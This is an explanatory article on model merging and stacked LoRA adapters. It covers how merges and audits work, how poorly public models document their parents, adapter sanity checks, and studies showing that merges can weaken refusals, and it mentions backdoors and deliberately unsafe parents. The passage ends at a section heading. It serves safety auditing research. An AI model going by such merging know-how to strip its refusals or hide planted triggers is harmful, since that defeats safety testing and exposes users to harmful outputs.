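# Model merging and stacked LoRA adapters as sources of unaudited model behavior

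## What are merged models and stacked LoRA adapters, and what does an audit of one establish?

Model merging combines the weights of two or more language models with the same architecture, number by number, and saves the result as a new model without further training. In stacking, an operator keeps one model loaded and adds several small weight updates, known as LoRA adapters, on top of it. Both techniques take little compute and produce a model that nobody trained as a whole and that often nobody has tested.

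The weights of a language model are the numbers that determine its output. The model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights (matrices) in each layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which a program gradually adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. Two models with the same architecture differ only in the values of their weights, so anyone can do arithmetic on the two sets.

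Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as medical questions or computer code. The model it starts from is the base model. The update, also called a task vector or delta, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights. Updates tend to be small. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers usually changed each weight by no more than 0.002.

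Safety training is fine-tuning that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It changes the same weights that hold grammar and arithmetic, so any operation on the weights can alter its effects. A merge can involve base models that have had safety training or ones that come straight from pretraining.

### The LoRA update

A full copy of a large model for every fine-tune takes up a great deal of storage. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids this by storing the update for each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns the formula, in the notation of *AILoRA* (2025), is

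$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8 or 16. Fine-tuning changes only $A$ and $B$ and keeps $W_0$ frozen. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the update is initially zero and training begins from exactly the base model.

A rank-$r$ adapter for an $m \times n$ matrix has $r(m+n)$ entries (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. People can therefore share adapters as small files, separately from the base model.

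The factor $\alpha/r$ matters to anyone who tests adapters because $\alpha$ is set outside the matrices $A$ and $B$, so the same matrices can give updates of different sizes. Using $\alpha = 32$ instead of 16, for example, doubles the update. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), doubling the rank would roughly double the update's size without this factor, and dividing by $r$ keeps the size about constant. Common practice sets $\alpha$ to $r$ or $2r$. Some high-rank adapters divide by $\sqrt{r}$ instead, and software that applied that rule to a rank-64 adapter trained with $\alpha/r$ would add an update eight times too large.

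### How merging works

The simplest recipe is a weighted average. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned an image model called CLIP 72 times with different training settings. The usual practice was to keep the best version and throw the rest away. They averaged the weights instead:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i c_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

where $\theta_i$ is the full list of weights of model $i$ and $c_i$ is its coefficient. The best single version scored 80.38% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A plain average of all 72 scored slightly lower, at 79.97%. A "greedy" average, which took the models in order of accuracy and kept each one only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, reached 81.03%. Accuracy was the only thing a candidate had to preserve.

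Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the updates $\tau_i$ in place of the full weights. A merge is then the base model plus a sum of scaled updates:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i c_i\,\tau_i$$

Adding one update to the base model with coefficient 1 gives back the fine-tuned model it came from. If the coefficients sum to 1, the formula reduces to the weighted average above, but they can also sum to more than 1, and individual coefficients can be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments. The base model produced toxic text 4.8% of the time and the fine-tuned model 57%. When they gave the same update a negative coefficient, subtracting it from the base model instead of adding it, the figure fell to 0.8%.

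Three other methods come up constantly in what people publish.

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) treats two sets of weights as arrows from a common origin and moves along the arc between their tips, while averaging moves along the straight line between them. Following the arc avoids the shrinkage that averaging causes when the arrows point in different directions. Fine-tunes of one base model usually point in almost the same direction, so the difference can be tiny. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of a small Google model both ways. The two merged models behaved almost identically, refusing 81.1% of attack prompts after averaging and 81.2% after SLERP.

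*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) first resets the small changes in each update to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction, up or down, in which the changes have the larger total size, and averages only the changes in that direction. One large change can therefore outweigh several small ones in the other direction.

DARE, introduced by Yu and colleagues, drops a randomly chosen share $p$ of the changes and divides the rest by $1-p$, which keeps the expected output of each layer the same. With $p = 0.9$, the remaining changes grow tenfold. Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes, and in some cases 99%, with little loss of ability.

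A toy model with three weights shows the differences. The base model is (1.00, −2.00, 0.50), fine-tune A has the update (0.40, 0.02, −0.30), and fine-tune B has the update (−0.20, 0.30, −0.10). Averaging adds half of each update to the base. The first weight becomes 1.00 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 1.10, the second −2.00 + 0.01 + 0.15 = −1.84, and the third 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30. TIES, if set to keep the two largest changes in each update, drops A's 0.02 and B's −0.10. The remaining changes to the first weight have opposite signs, and TIES keeps A's +0.40 because it is larger than B's −0.20. The other two weights have only one remaining change each.

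| Recipe | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tune A | 1.40 | −1.98 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.80 | −1.70 | 0.40 |
| Average (coefficients 0.5 and 0.5) | 1.10 | −1.84 | 0.30 |
| Added updates (coefficients 1 and 1) | 1.20 | −1.68 | 0.10 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.11 | −1.85 | 0.30 |
| TIES, coefficient 1 | 1.40 | −1.70 | 0.20 |
| DARE with $p = 0.5$, then average (one random draw) | 1.40 | −1.68 | 0.40 |

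The DARE row would come out differently with another random draw. TIES is deterministic, but "a TIES merge of A and B" can still describe many different models, because the formula and settings vary between papers. Yadav and colleagues divide the surviving changes by the number of models that agree on the sign. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives the formula with a division by the number of all models in the merge, which in the toy case produces (1.20, −1.85, 0.35). It also keeps the top 10% of changes and scales the result by 0.1, while the default recipe of Yadav and colleagues keeps 20% and scales by 1.

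It is a little surprising that the average of two working models works at all. The usual explanation is a shared starting point. Fine-tunes of one base model stay close to it, and close to each other, in a region where the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is low throughout. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, express this as a bound. The loss of the half-and-half average exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most

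$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss surface curves. The closer the parents, the smaller the possible damage. Models trained separately from scratch lack this protection, since each arranges its internal units in its own arbitrary order and averaging mixes up units that do different jobs. The bound explains why merges tend to work. As a guarantee about a particular merge it is weak, because nobody has a good value of $L$ for a network with billions of weights, and a low loss on medical questions implies nothing about refusals.

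Software made model merging a mass hobby. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the mergekit toolkit, which reads a short text file naming the method, the input models and the coefficients, and can run on a laptop with no graphics card. It can also copy whole layers from several models into one larger one, which hobbyists call "frankenmerging". A companion web page uploads the finished model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. By the time of the paper, people had used the toolkit to merge thousands of models. The paper demonstrates the toolkit by merging a medical model with the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and scores the results on six question-answering benchmarks. It reports no test of whether the merged models still refused harmful requests.

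The gains from merging can be slight. Hitit and colleagues used six methods to merge public fine-tunes of four base models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only adding the fine-tuning updates together reliably beat the base model, generally by less than 1%. Their TIES merges stayed close to the base model, which is expected with a coefficient of only 0.1.

### Stacking, swapping and routing

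Stacking means applying two or more adapters to the same base model at the same time. Take one layer with weight matrix $W_0$ and input $x$. In ordinary, linear stacking the software computes the base model's output, computes each adapter's contribution separately, and adds them up:

$$W_0x + \sum_i c_i \frac{\alpha_i}{r_i} B_i A_i x \;=\; \Big(W_0 + \sum_i c_i \frac{\alpha_i}{r_i} B_i A_i\Big)x$$

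The right-hand side is the formula for a merge by added updates. Apart from rounding, stacking two adapters gives the same model as merging them into the weights at the same coefficients, so a finding about one largely holds for the other. Results for TIES, SLERP and DARE do not carry over automatically, because these methods are not simple weighted sums. A tool that averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately before multiplying them also produces a different model, because the product contains cross terms such as $B_1A_2$ that belong to neither adapter.

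Although the weights add up in this way, the combined model's behavior is not the sum of the separate behaviors, because each layer passes its output through nonlinear functions to the next. The second adapter in a stack receives inputs that the first has already altered, and such inputs may never have appeared in its training.

Adapter swapping changes which adapter applies from one request to the next while the base model stays in memory. A company might use it to serve its legal and customer-service assistants from one base model. Each request runs on one base model and one adapter, so the operator can list and test every configuration (an exact combination of base model, adapters and coefficients). Stacking makes this list grow fast. Ten adapters, each either on or off at a fixed coefficient, give 1,024 configurations, including the bare base model. In adapter routing, a program, often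 a learned one, picks an adapter or a blend of adapters for each request. If the blend can take any coefficients, no finite list covers every configuration that users of a live service may encounter.

### What an audit establishes

At its most basic, an audit of a language model is a set of tests whose conditions and results the auditor records. It establishes only how one identified set of weights behaved on those tests.

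An auditor can identify the exact model tested by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file that in practice changes if any number in the file changes. Each row of the toy table would have its own hash. Audits of fine-tune A and fine-tune B cover only those two rows, so applying their findings to the average of A and B is an inference that may not be sound. An adapter has no behavior on its own. An auditor can only test it on some base model with some coefficient, so a report that an adapter "passed" is incomplete unless it names both.

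An audit's result also depends on the test conditions. The same weights can answer differently under another system prompt, or when the software picks each next word partly at random. Yu and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most likely word. Hitit and colleagues ran their benchmarks without the chat format, which marks who is speaking. That may matter little for multiple-choice questions, but safety training mostly uses conversations in chat format, so a refusal test without it could be misleading.

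The number of tests also limits what an audit establishes. If a model complies with none of 200 harmful requests, its true compliance rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is almost no evidence about other kinds of requests, including any that contain a hidden trigger (an input pattern that sets off a planted behavior).

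### The harmful-response rate and its judges

The most common summary of a safety test is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Papers also call it the attack success rate or harmful score. A low rate is good only if the model remains useful, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Choudhary and colleagues therefore measure both how often a model refuses attack prompts and how often it answers harmless ones. Their base model, which already follows instructions, refused 28.7% of the attack prompts and answered 92.9% of the harmless ones. Fine-tuning it to refuse attacks raised the first figure to 88.0% but lowered the second to 73.8%.

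Somebody has to decide which answers count as compliance, and with thousands of answers that is nearly always a program. One kind of automatic judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as harmful. Another kind is itself a language model, which reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer gives real help. The two can disagree about the very same text. Imagine 100 answers to harmful requests:

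- 60 are plain refusals.
- 15 are complete, usable instructions.
- 6 open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway.
- 19 contain no refusal but ramble or miss the point.

The phrase-matching judge gives a rate of 34% because it counts usable instructions and rambling responses. The content-based judge gives 21% because it counts usable instructions and responses that apologize but then help. Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. The gap could be wide for merged models, since a bad merge can damage a model's coherence as well as its refusals.

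The choice of measure would probably matter for one model in the study by Choudhary and colleagues. Besides the refusing model, they fine-tuned one to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-step scale. That model refused 0.8% of the attack prompts, so by refusal count it looks far more dangerous than the base model. But it was trained to reply with structured grades, so many of the attacks it didn't refuse may have received only a grade. A judge scoring whether the answers would help an attacker might well have rated it among the safest models in the study.

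Language-model judges apply whatever definition of harm their instructions contain, can misread long or technical answers, and may score the same answers differently after an update. A ten-point difference between a parent and its merge is therefore meaningful only if the same judge scored both on the same requests, and it is more reliable if people have checked a sample of the verdicts by hand. If an auditor keeps the full answers as well as the rate, someone else can score them again later with another judge.

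## Where do public merges and adapters come from, and how well are they documented?

Most public merges and adapters are on Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload a model. Models are stored there in repositories, which are folders of files that usually hold one model or one adapter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million.

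Published totals rarely separate merges and adapters from ordinary fine-tunes and quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on its site, according to Constellation Research, and the number had grown by 180 to 210 a day since January. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Alibaba may be including derivatives on other sites, and Hugging Face may be missing derivatives whose uploaders never recorded the parent model.

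Most uploaders are outside the companies that train base models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed five years of Hugging Face download records and found a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models or build adapters for them. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8% of downloads and international or online communities for another 23.8%. Most uploads get little use. Of the 1.88 million models in the data, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

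Hugging Face also hosts a public collection of merges, *mergekit community*, which receives models from Mergekit's companion web page. One model there is named Qwen2.5-14B-ties-1M, which identifies the model family and the merging method but not the parent models or the coefficients.

### What the hub records about a model's parents

A model card is a text file that an uploader can add to a repository to describe the model. It can begin with a block of structured entries, including `base_model`, which identifies the model's parents. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader of a fine-tune, adapter or quantized copy enters the parent model's Hugging Face ID, and the uploader of a merge lists two or more. The site then infers which of these four types the upload is, unless the uploader specifies it.

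Many software libraries fill in some of these entries automatically during an upload. Otherwise the uploader types them in or leaves them out. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a unit of its online course, describes cards as optional. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that nobody verifies the entries. Hugging Face once ran a volunteer drive to fill in missing entries by hand.

Even a complete and honest entry names only the parents and has no place for the merging method, settings or coefficients. For example, an entry that correctly lists fine-tunes A and B from the toy model in the previous section would fit all five merged rows of that table. The names may also not identify the exact weights used, because the owner of a repository can replace its files and keep the name. Some uploaders publish the full mergekit configuration, so an auditor could in principle repeat the merge and check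 that it gives the same weights.

### How many models lack a documented parent

Bin Adil and Aamir write that more than 60% of models on the site document no parentage, a figure they take from Horwitz and colleagues' atlas of the site. The atlas paper, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), gives a figure of over 60%, but for models without any model card. The two measures differ slightly, because a model can have a card that omits its parent, and a model trained from scratch has no parent to document.

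Estimates of how many models lack cards also differ. Laufer and colleagues found that only about 33% of their 1.86 million models had no card. They seem to have counted nearly any text as a card, since the shortest was 11 characters long. The atlas may have used a stricter definition or covered different models.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) is older but more useful to auditors because it examined what the cards contain. Of the more than 800,000 models it covers, at least 36% had no card. A language model read the remaining cards and found no useful information about the model's origin in about 35% of them. That left roughly 330,000 models with informative cards, but a manual check of 500 suggested that fewer than half of these cards listed the actual parent. Many listed only the family's original base model. By this estimate, at most about one model in five had a card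 that listed its immediate parent.

These percentages count every repository equally, and the evidence is mixed on whether widely used models are better documented. Longpre and colleagues hired trained annotators to establish details of the 2,875 models that topped the weekly download charts, such as which models they derive from, because the site's metadata often lacks this information. They also found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

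### What an auditor loses

An auditor who receives a merged model with no model card doesn't know which models it was made from, so they can't look up earlier tests of those models or compare their weights with the merged model's. They also have no description of the training data to suggest which behaviors to look for. They have to test the merged model as if it were entirely new, which takes a lot of work and is unlikely to uncover hidden triggers.

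Methods that estimate a model's parents from its weights can recover part of this, and a later section covers them. But finding a parent helps only if somebody has examined it, and model families on the site can span many generations. Laufer and colleagues found 146 recorded derivatives of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. An audit of IBM's original covers only one of those 147 models. They found other chains on the site of nearly 40 generations. They could follow only the links that uploaders had recorded, so the real families are presumably larger.

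### Two checks for public adapters

Adapters can go wrong in an additional way because an adapter is only an update, and someone else supplies the base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two checks to run on a public adapter before merging it.

For the first, the tester opens the adapter's configuration file, reads the name of the base model in it, and rejects the adapter unless the name exactly matches the model the tester plans to use. The second check measures the size of the update and rejects the adapter if it is close to zero. The size is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes:

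$$\Big(\sum_{\ell} \lVert s\,B_\ell A_\ell \rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/2} > 1.0$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers and $s$ is the scaling factor, $\alpha/r$ or $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$. The check uses the finished update and not the separate matrices because the same update can come from many different pairs of $A$ and $B$.

The cutoff of 1.0 is a judgment call. Aharon and colleagues write that any cutoff from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same verdicts on their candidates, but one of the adapters they accepted has a size of 1.07, so the verdicts stay the same only up to that value. The adapter they rejected for its size measured 0.02, well below that range.

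To see how common these faults are, they searched the site for adapters for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and drew 40 at random from each set of results. Of the 80 adapters, 62 loaded properly and 6 (7.5%) passed both checks. They later did the same for three more models.

| Base model in the search | Passed, out of 40 | Different base model (share of those that loaded) | Near-zero update (share of those that loaded) |
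|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6 | 43% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0 | 96% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 81% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 91% | 3% |

The pass rate roughly estimates the chance that someone who searches for a model by name and picks a result gets an adapter that fits. It doesn't show that more than 90% of public adapters are broken, because most of the Mistral adapters were for version 0.1 or 0.2 and may work perfectly well with those versions. The sample also reflects the site's search ranking rather than all uploads. Search results are probably the right population here, since people do find adapters by searching.

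### How much damage one unsuitable adapter can do

Aharon and colleagues then measured what the rejected adapters do in a merge, using the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. They started with four adapters that had passed, covering math, code, medicine and general language tasks, and also had two that had failed. One of the failed adapters was the near-zero one, supposedly for code. The other adapter's page on the site described it as compatible with Llama-3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama-3 as the base model. The two versions have the same architecture, so the adapter loads on either without an error.

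They merged different combinations by simple addition, with every coefficient set to 1. They tested the results on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math problems) and HumanEval (164 short programming tasks).

| Merged into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| The four passing adapters | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| The four plus the near-zero adapter | 61.2% | 47.6% |
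| The four plus the Llama-3 adapter | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| The four plus both rejected adapters | 36.7% | 42.7% |
| Both rejected adapters in place of the code and medical ones | 49.1% | 40.2% |

When the two rejected adapters replaced two sound ones, the drop in GSM8K score grew from 9.2 points to 21.7. The Llama-3 adapter caused nearly all of the increase, and the near-zero adapter had almost no effect. A researcher who had skipped the checks could easily have blamed the merging method for the larger drop.

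Aharon and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatched base model, but their experiment doesn't rule out the size of the Llama-3 adapter's update as a cause. That update has a size of 46, compared with 16.6 for the largest of the other four, and might have hurt the merge even on the right base model. They did not test the adapter on Llama-3 or scale it down. The practical advice holds either way, but a check for unusually large updates would be a sensible addition.

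A quick behavior test did not expose this adapter. On ten short prompts, the model's most likely next word stayed the same 80% of the time with the harmful adapter and only 60% of the time with the sound math adapter, so the harmful one appeared to change the model less. Only the name in the configuration file revealed the problem. If the adapter's creator had entered the wrong name there, both checks would have missed it.

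### What adapters that pass still cost

In the main run, merging the four passing adapters together by plain addition lowered GSM8K by 10.5 points and HumanEval by 18.3. (The table's 9.2 comes from a later run of the same merge with newer test software.) Halving every update before adding it brought GSM8K back to 70.5%, within 0.2 points of the base model. HumanEval still fell by 6.7 points, but with only 164 tasks, that drop is not clearly distinguishable from chance.

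The individual adapters accounted for much of the GSM8K loss. Applied alone, the math adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points, the general language adapter lowered it by 5.3, the code adapter lowered it by 2.2, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. The last two changes are small enough to be noise. The four changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the merge lost, so in this case separate tests would have predicted the result quite well.

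The same sum fails when the merge includes the Llama-3 adapter. By that sum, the code and medical adapters together should lower the score by only 0.6 points, but adding them to the merge with both rejected adapters lowered it by 12.4 points. The effect of a component therefore depended on what else was in the merge, and tests of the code and medical adapters alone did not reveal this.

Passing the checks also doesn't show that an adapter is good. Two of four hand-picked adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 passed, and one of those two, used alone, cut GSM8K accuracy from 49.8% to 36.5%.

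### Merging strangers' models at a larger scale

Hitit and colleagues got small gains from plain addition in a wider trial. For each base model, they collected 12 public fine-tunes made for different purposes and merged random selections of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 of them, with 15 random draws per size. Plain addition did steadily better as they merged more fine-tunes.

Adding up to 12 updates at full strength helped in Hitit and colleagues' tests, while adding four lowered scores by 10 points or more in Aharon and colleagues' tests. The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the difference. Most of the benchmarks that Hitit and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so the model only has to rank the right option above the others. On GSM8K and HumanEval, it has to write a whole solution, and one mistake can ruin it. The sizes of the updates could also matter. An auditor who sees good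 benchmark averages for a merge should therefore ask what kind of benchmarks they were.

The largest pool of adapters so far seems to be the one Liu and colleagues (2026) merged, about 1,000 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to Aharon and colleagues, Liu's team filtered out only adapters with the wrong matrix shapes or invalid numbers. Neither filter would catch an adapter made for Llama-3, which has the right shapes and valid numbers. If the pool resembled the search results above, many of its adapters were made for another model or did nothing, and that alone would make the measured value of recycling adapters too low.

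All of this concerns whether an adapter works. Aharon and colleagues state that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor or weaken the model's refusals, which they treat as a separate safety problem. Their math and coding tests could not have detected this because neither task involves refusing a request. The 16 benchmarks Hitit and colleagues used do not measure refusals either.

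## Does ordinary merging weaken safety training?

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested whether merging weakens safety training in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They merged language models using several popular methods, gave the merged models a fixed set of harmful requests, and labeled the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They found that merging passes on misalignment as well as skills. If one parent complies with harmful requests, merging it with safety-trained models tends to produce a model that complies too.

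The merging formulas give no reason to expect otherwise, since an update that weakens refusals enters the sum like any other.

The remedy from Hammoud and colleagues builds on methods that search for the coefficients automatically. These methods try different coefficients, measure how well each resulting model does on sample data, and keep the best ones. If the sample data contains only math problems, a merge that solves them gets a top score even if it no longer refuses harmful requests. Hammoud and colleagues treat safety as another skill to preserve, so they generated artificial safety examples and added them to the sample data to make the search reward safe answers too.

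The search has to run again for every new merge, and it can't create refusals that no parent has, because it only chooses among blends of the given parents. It can lower the coefficient of a misaligned parent, but the merged model then probably loses some of the skill that parent was meant to add.

### Merges of parents that refuse

Most people who merge models don't intend to include a misaligned one. Two papers from 2026 measure what merging does when nobody has tampered with the parent models or is trying to bypass refusals.

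In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on five ordinary datasets, two of general instructions, two of coding exercises and one of math problems. They then merged all ten possible pairs of fine-tunes by adding the updates. For Llama 2, the ten merges on average complied with almost none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard benchmark. One merge could have complied more often than the average, but not with a large share of the requests. If the average were 1%, for example, no single merge could have exceeded 10%.

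The other measurement comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. That paper is mainly about parents deliberately altered to become unsafe when merged, which the next section covers. As a control, Li and colleagues also merged the unaltered parents and tested them on AdvBench. In each model family, one parent was a chat model and the other was an instruction-tuned model from a different team.

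| Model family | Chat parent | Second parent | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% (Tulu 2) | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% (Tulu 3) | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% (OpenChat 3.5) | 24.0% |

All three merges have harmful-response rates close to those of their parents. The Llama 3 merge is slightly worse than both parents. It complied with about 16 of the 520 requests and its worse parent with about 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The Mistral merge complied with one request in four because its parents already did. When Li and colleagues had not fixed a merge's settings in advance, they tried several and reported the one with the highest harmful-response rate. If they did the same for these controls, the figures are the worst of several attempts, which makes them more reassuring.

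### How much depends on the base model

Both papers merged only a few models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three safety-trained base models. They added either a harmless math adapter or the update from a public "uncensored" fine-tune, a model modified so that it no longer refuses, to each base model. They used four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, and tested every merge on the same 400 requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

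| Safety-trained base model | Alone | With math added | With the uncensored update added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% | Below 17% at every coefficient, lowest 7% | Rises with the coefficient, up to 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | Below 20% at every coefficient, lowest 9% | Rises with the coefficient, up to 61% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The uncensored update raised the harmful-response rate, as Hammoud and colleagues would have predicted. The math adapter's effect depended on the base model. It did no harm to Llama and Qwen and even seemed to make them safer, but Ma and colleagues traced most of that gain to how their judges scored requests for copyrighted text, and they don't count it as a real benefit. On Mistral, the math adapter raised the harmful-response rate about as much as the uncensored update did, though the skill it added was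 harmless.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the original safety training. Mistral initially refused only about half of the requests, and almost any change in the weights may weaken refusals that are already fragile. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on a single base model with weak safety training, which may differ from the other two in other ways.

The merging method made little difference. For a given base model, skill and coefficient, the four methods gave harmful-response rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other. What was merged, and at what coefficients, is therefore a better guide to whether the resulting model will refuse harmful requests than the method used. Later methods designed to preserve refusals may do better than these four, which treat all updates alike.

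Benchmark scores would not have revealed the damage. In a separate check, Ma and colleagues edited the Qwen model to weaken its refusals. Its harmful-response rate rose from 20% to 64%, while its score on the GSM8K math problems fell only from 80% to 79%.

### Mixing an untuned model back in

Some people deliberately merge a safety-trained model with an untuned one. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant and usually includes safety training, tends to make a model overconfident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' average confidence in their answers rose from about 40% before this training to over 90% after it, with little change in accuracy. They tried to undo this overconfidence by blending the tuned weights with the untuned ones.

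The merged models did well on difficult multiple-choice tests. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, an equal merge of the untuned and tuned models answered 44.1% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 42.4% for the untuned model and 39.8% for the tuned one. The merge also had half the tuned model's calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy). Hu and colleagues suggest equal shares as a simple default.

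They also ran two safety tests on the blends. One was ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful statements, where a higher score is safer. The table also includes scores on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

| Share of tuned weights | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untuned) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
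| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 100% (tuned) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

When the untuned model made up only 10% of the merge, Gemma's ToxiGen score dropped by 28 points, about two thirds of the way to the untuned model's score. A drop in proportion to the weights would have been about 4 points. Qwen's score dropped to slightly below its untuned model's. Gemma's instruction-following score fell by less than one point, so someone trying out this merge would probably notice no difference from the tuned model. At the suggested default of equal shares, Gemma's ToxiGen score was no better than the untuned model's.

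It's less clear what the ToxiGen score measures. Hu and colleagues describe it as toxicity in generated text, but the test software they used normally shows the model a statement and asks whether it is hateful. The Gemma merges with up to 50% tuned weight all scored 43.2 or 43.3, as they would if each model gave the same answer to every question. If the software was used in the normal way, the sweep measured how well the models recognize hateful statements, and a 28-point drop in that score doesn't imply a similar drop in how often they refuse harmful requests.

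The other test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics such as biological weapons, where a higher score means the model knows more dangerous facts. The scores barely changed. The Gemma merges scored between 57.2 and 58.8, compared with 56.2 for the untuned model and 56.4 for the tuned one.

### The "safety floor" argument

Hu and colleagues conclude from these results that merging adds no new risk to the community. They argue that the untuned model is already public and that any merge between it and its tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", which makes the untuned model a "Safety Floor".

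The paper's own figures don't quite support the middle step of its argument. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the untuned model on ToxiGen. All nine Gemma merges scored above both parents on the hazardous-knowledge test, beating the tuned parent by up to 2.4 points. These gaps are small, and the nine merges in each family are so similar that their agreement is weak evidence. But the Gemma result is consistent with the rest of the paper, which shows that merges often answer difficult questions better than either parent, and there is no obvious reason why that gain should exclude difficult questions about pathogens.

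Ranking models on a single scale from safe to unsafe ignores how helpful they are. An untuned model refuses few requests, but it is also a poor assistant. Gemma's untuned version followed only 19.4% of IFEval instructions, while the merge with 90% tuned weight followed 76.2%. A merge that stays helpful but refuses less than its tuned parent could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either parent.

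The best defense of the argument is that a determined misuser doesn't need somebody else's merge. Anyone with both public models can blend them in minutes, and uncensored fine-tunes like the ones Ma and colleagues used can be downloaded. One more merge on Hugging Face probably changes very little for such people. As a claim about the total risk in the world, this is reasonable, provided that the untuned weights really are public.

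The comparison with the untuned model has no bearing on what the user of a particular merge may assume. Suppose a school wants a homework assistant and picks a merge of Gemma-3-12B because Google's tuned version did well on safety tests. The school would never have used the untuned model, so it doesn't help to know that the merge is no worse than that. The school needs to know how far the merge falls short of the tuned parent, and on ToxiGen even the mildest blend falls 28 points short. Hu and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they ask that any merge chosen for its accuracy and calibration also go through "rigorous and comprehensive safety testing".

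### Refusals kept, harm grading lost

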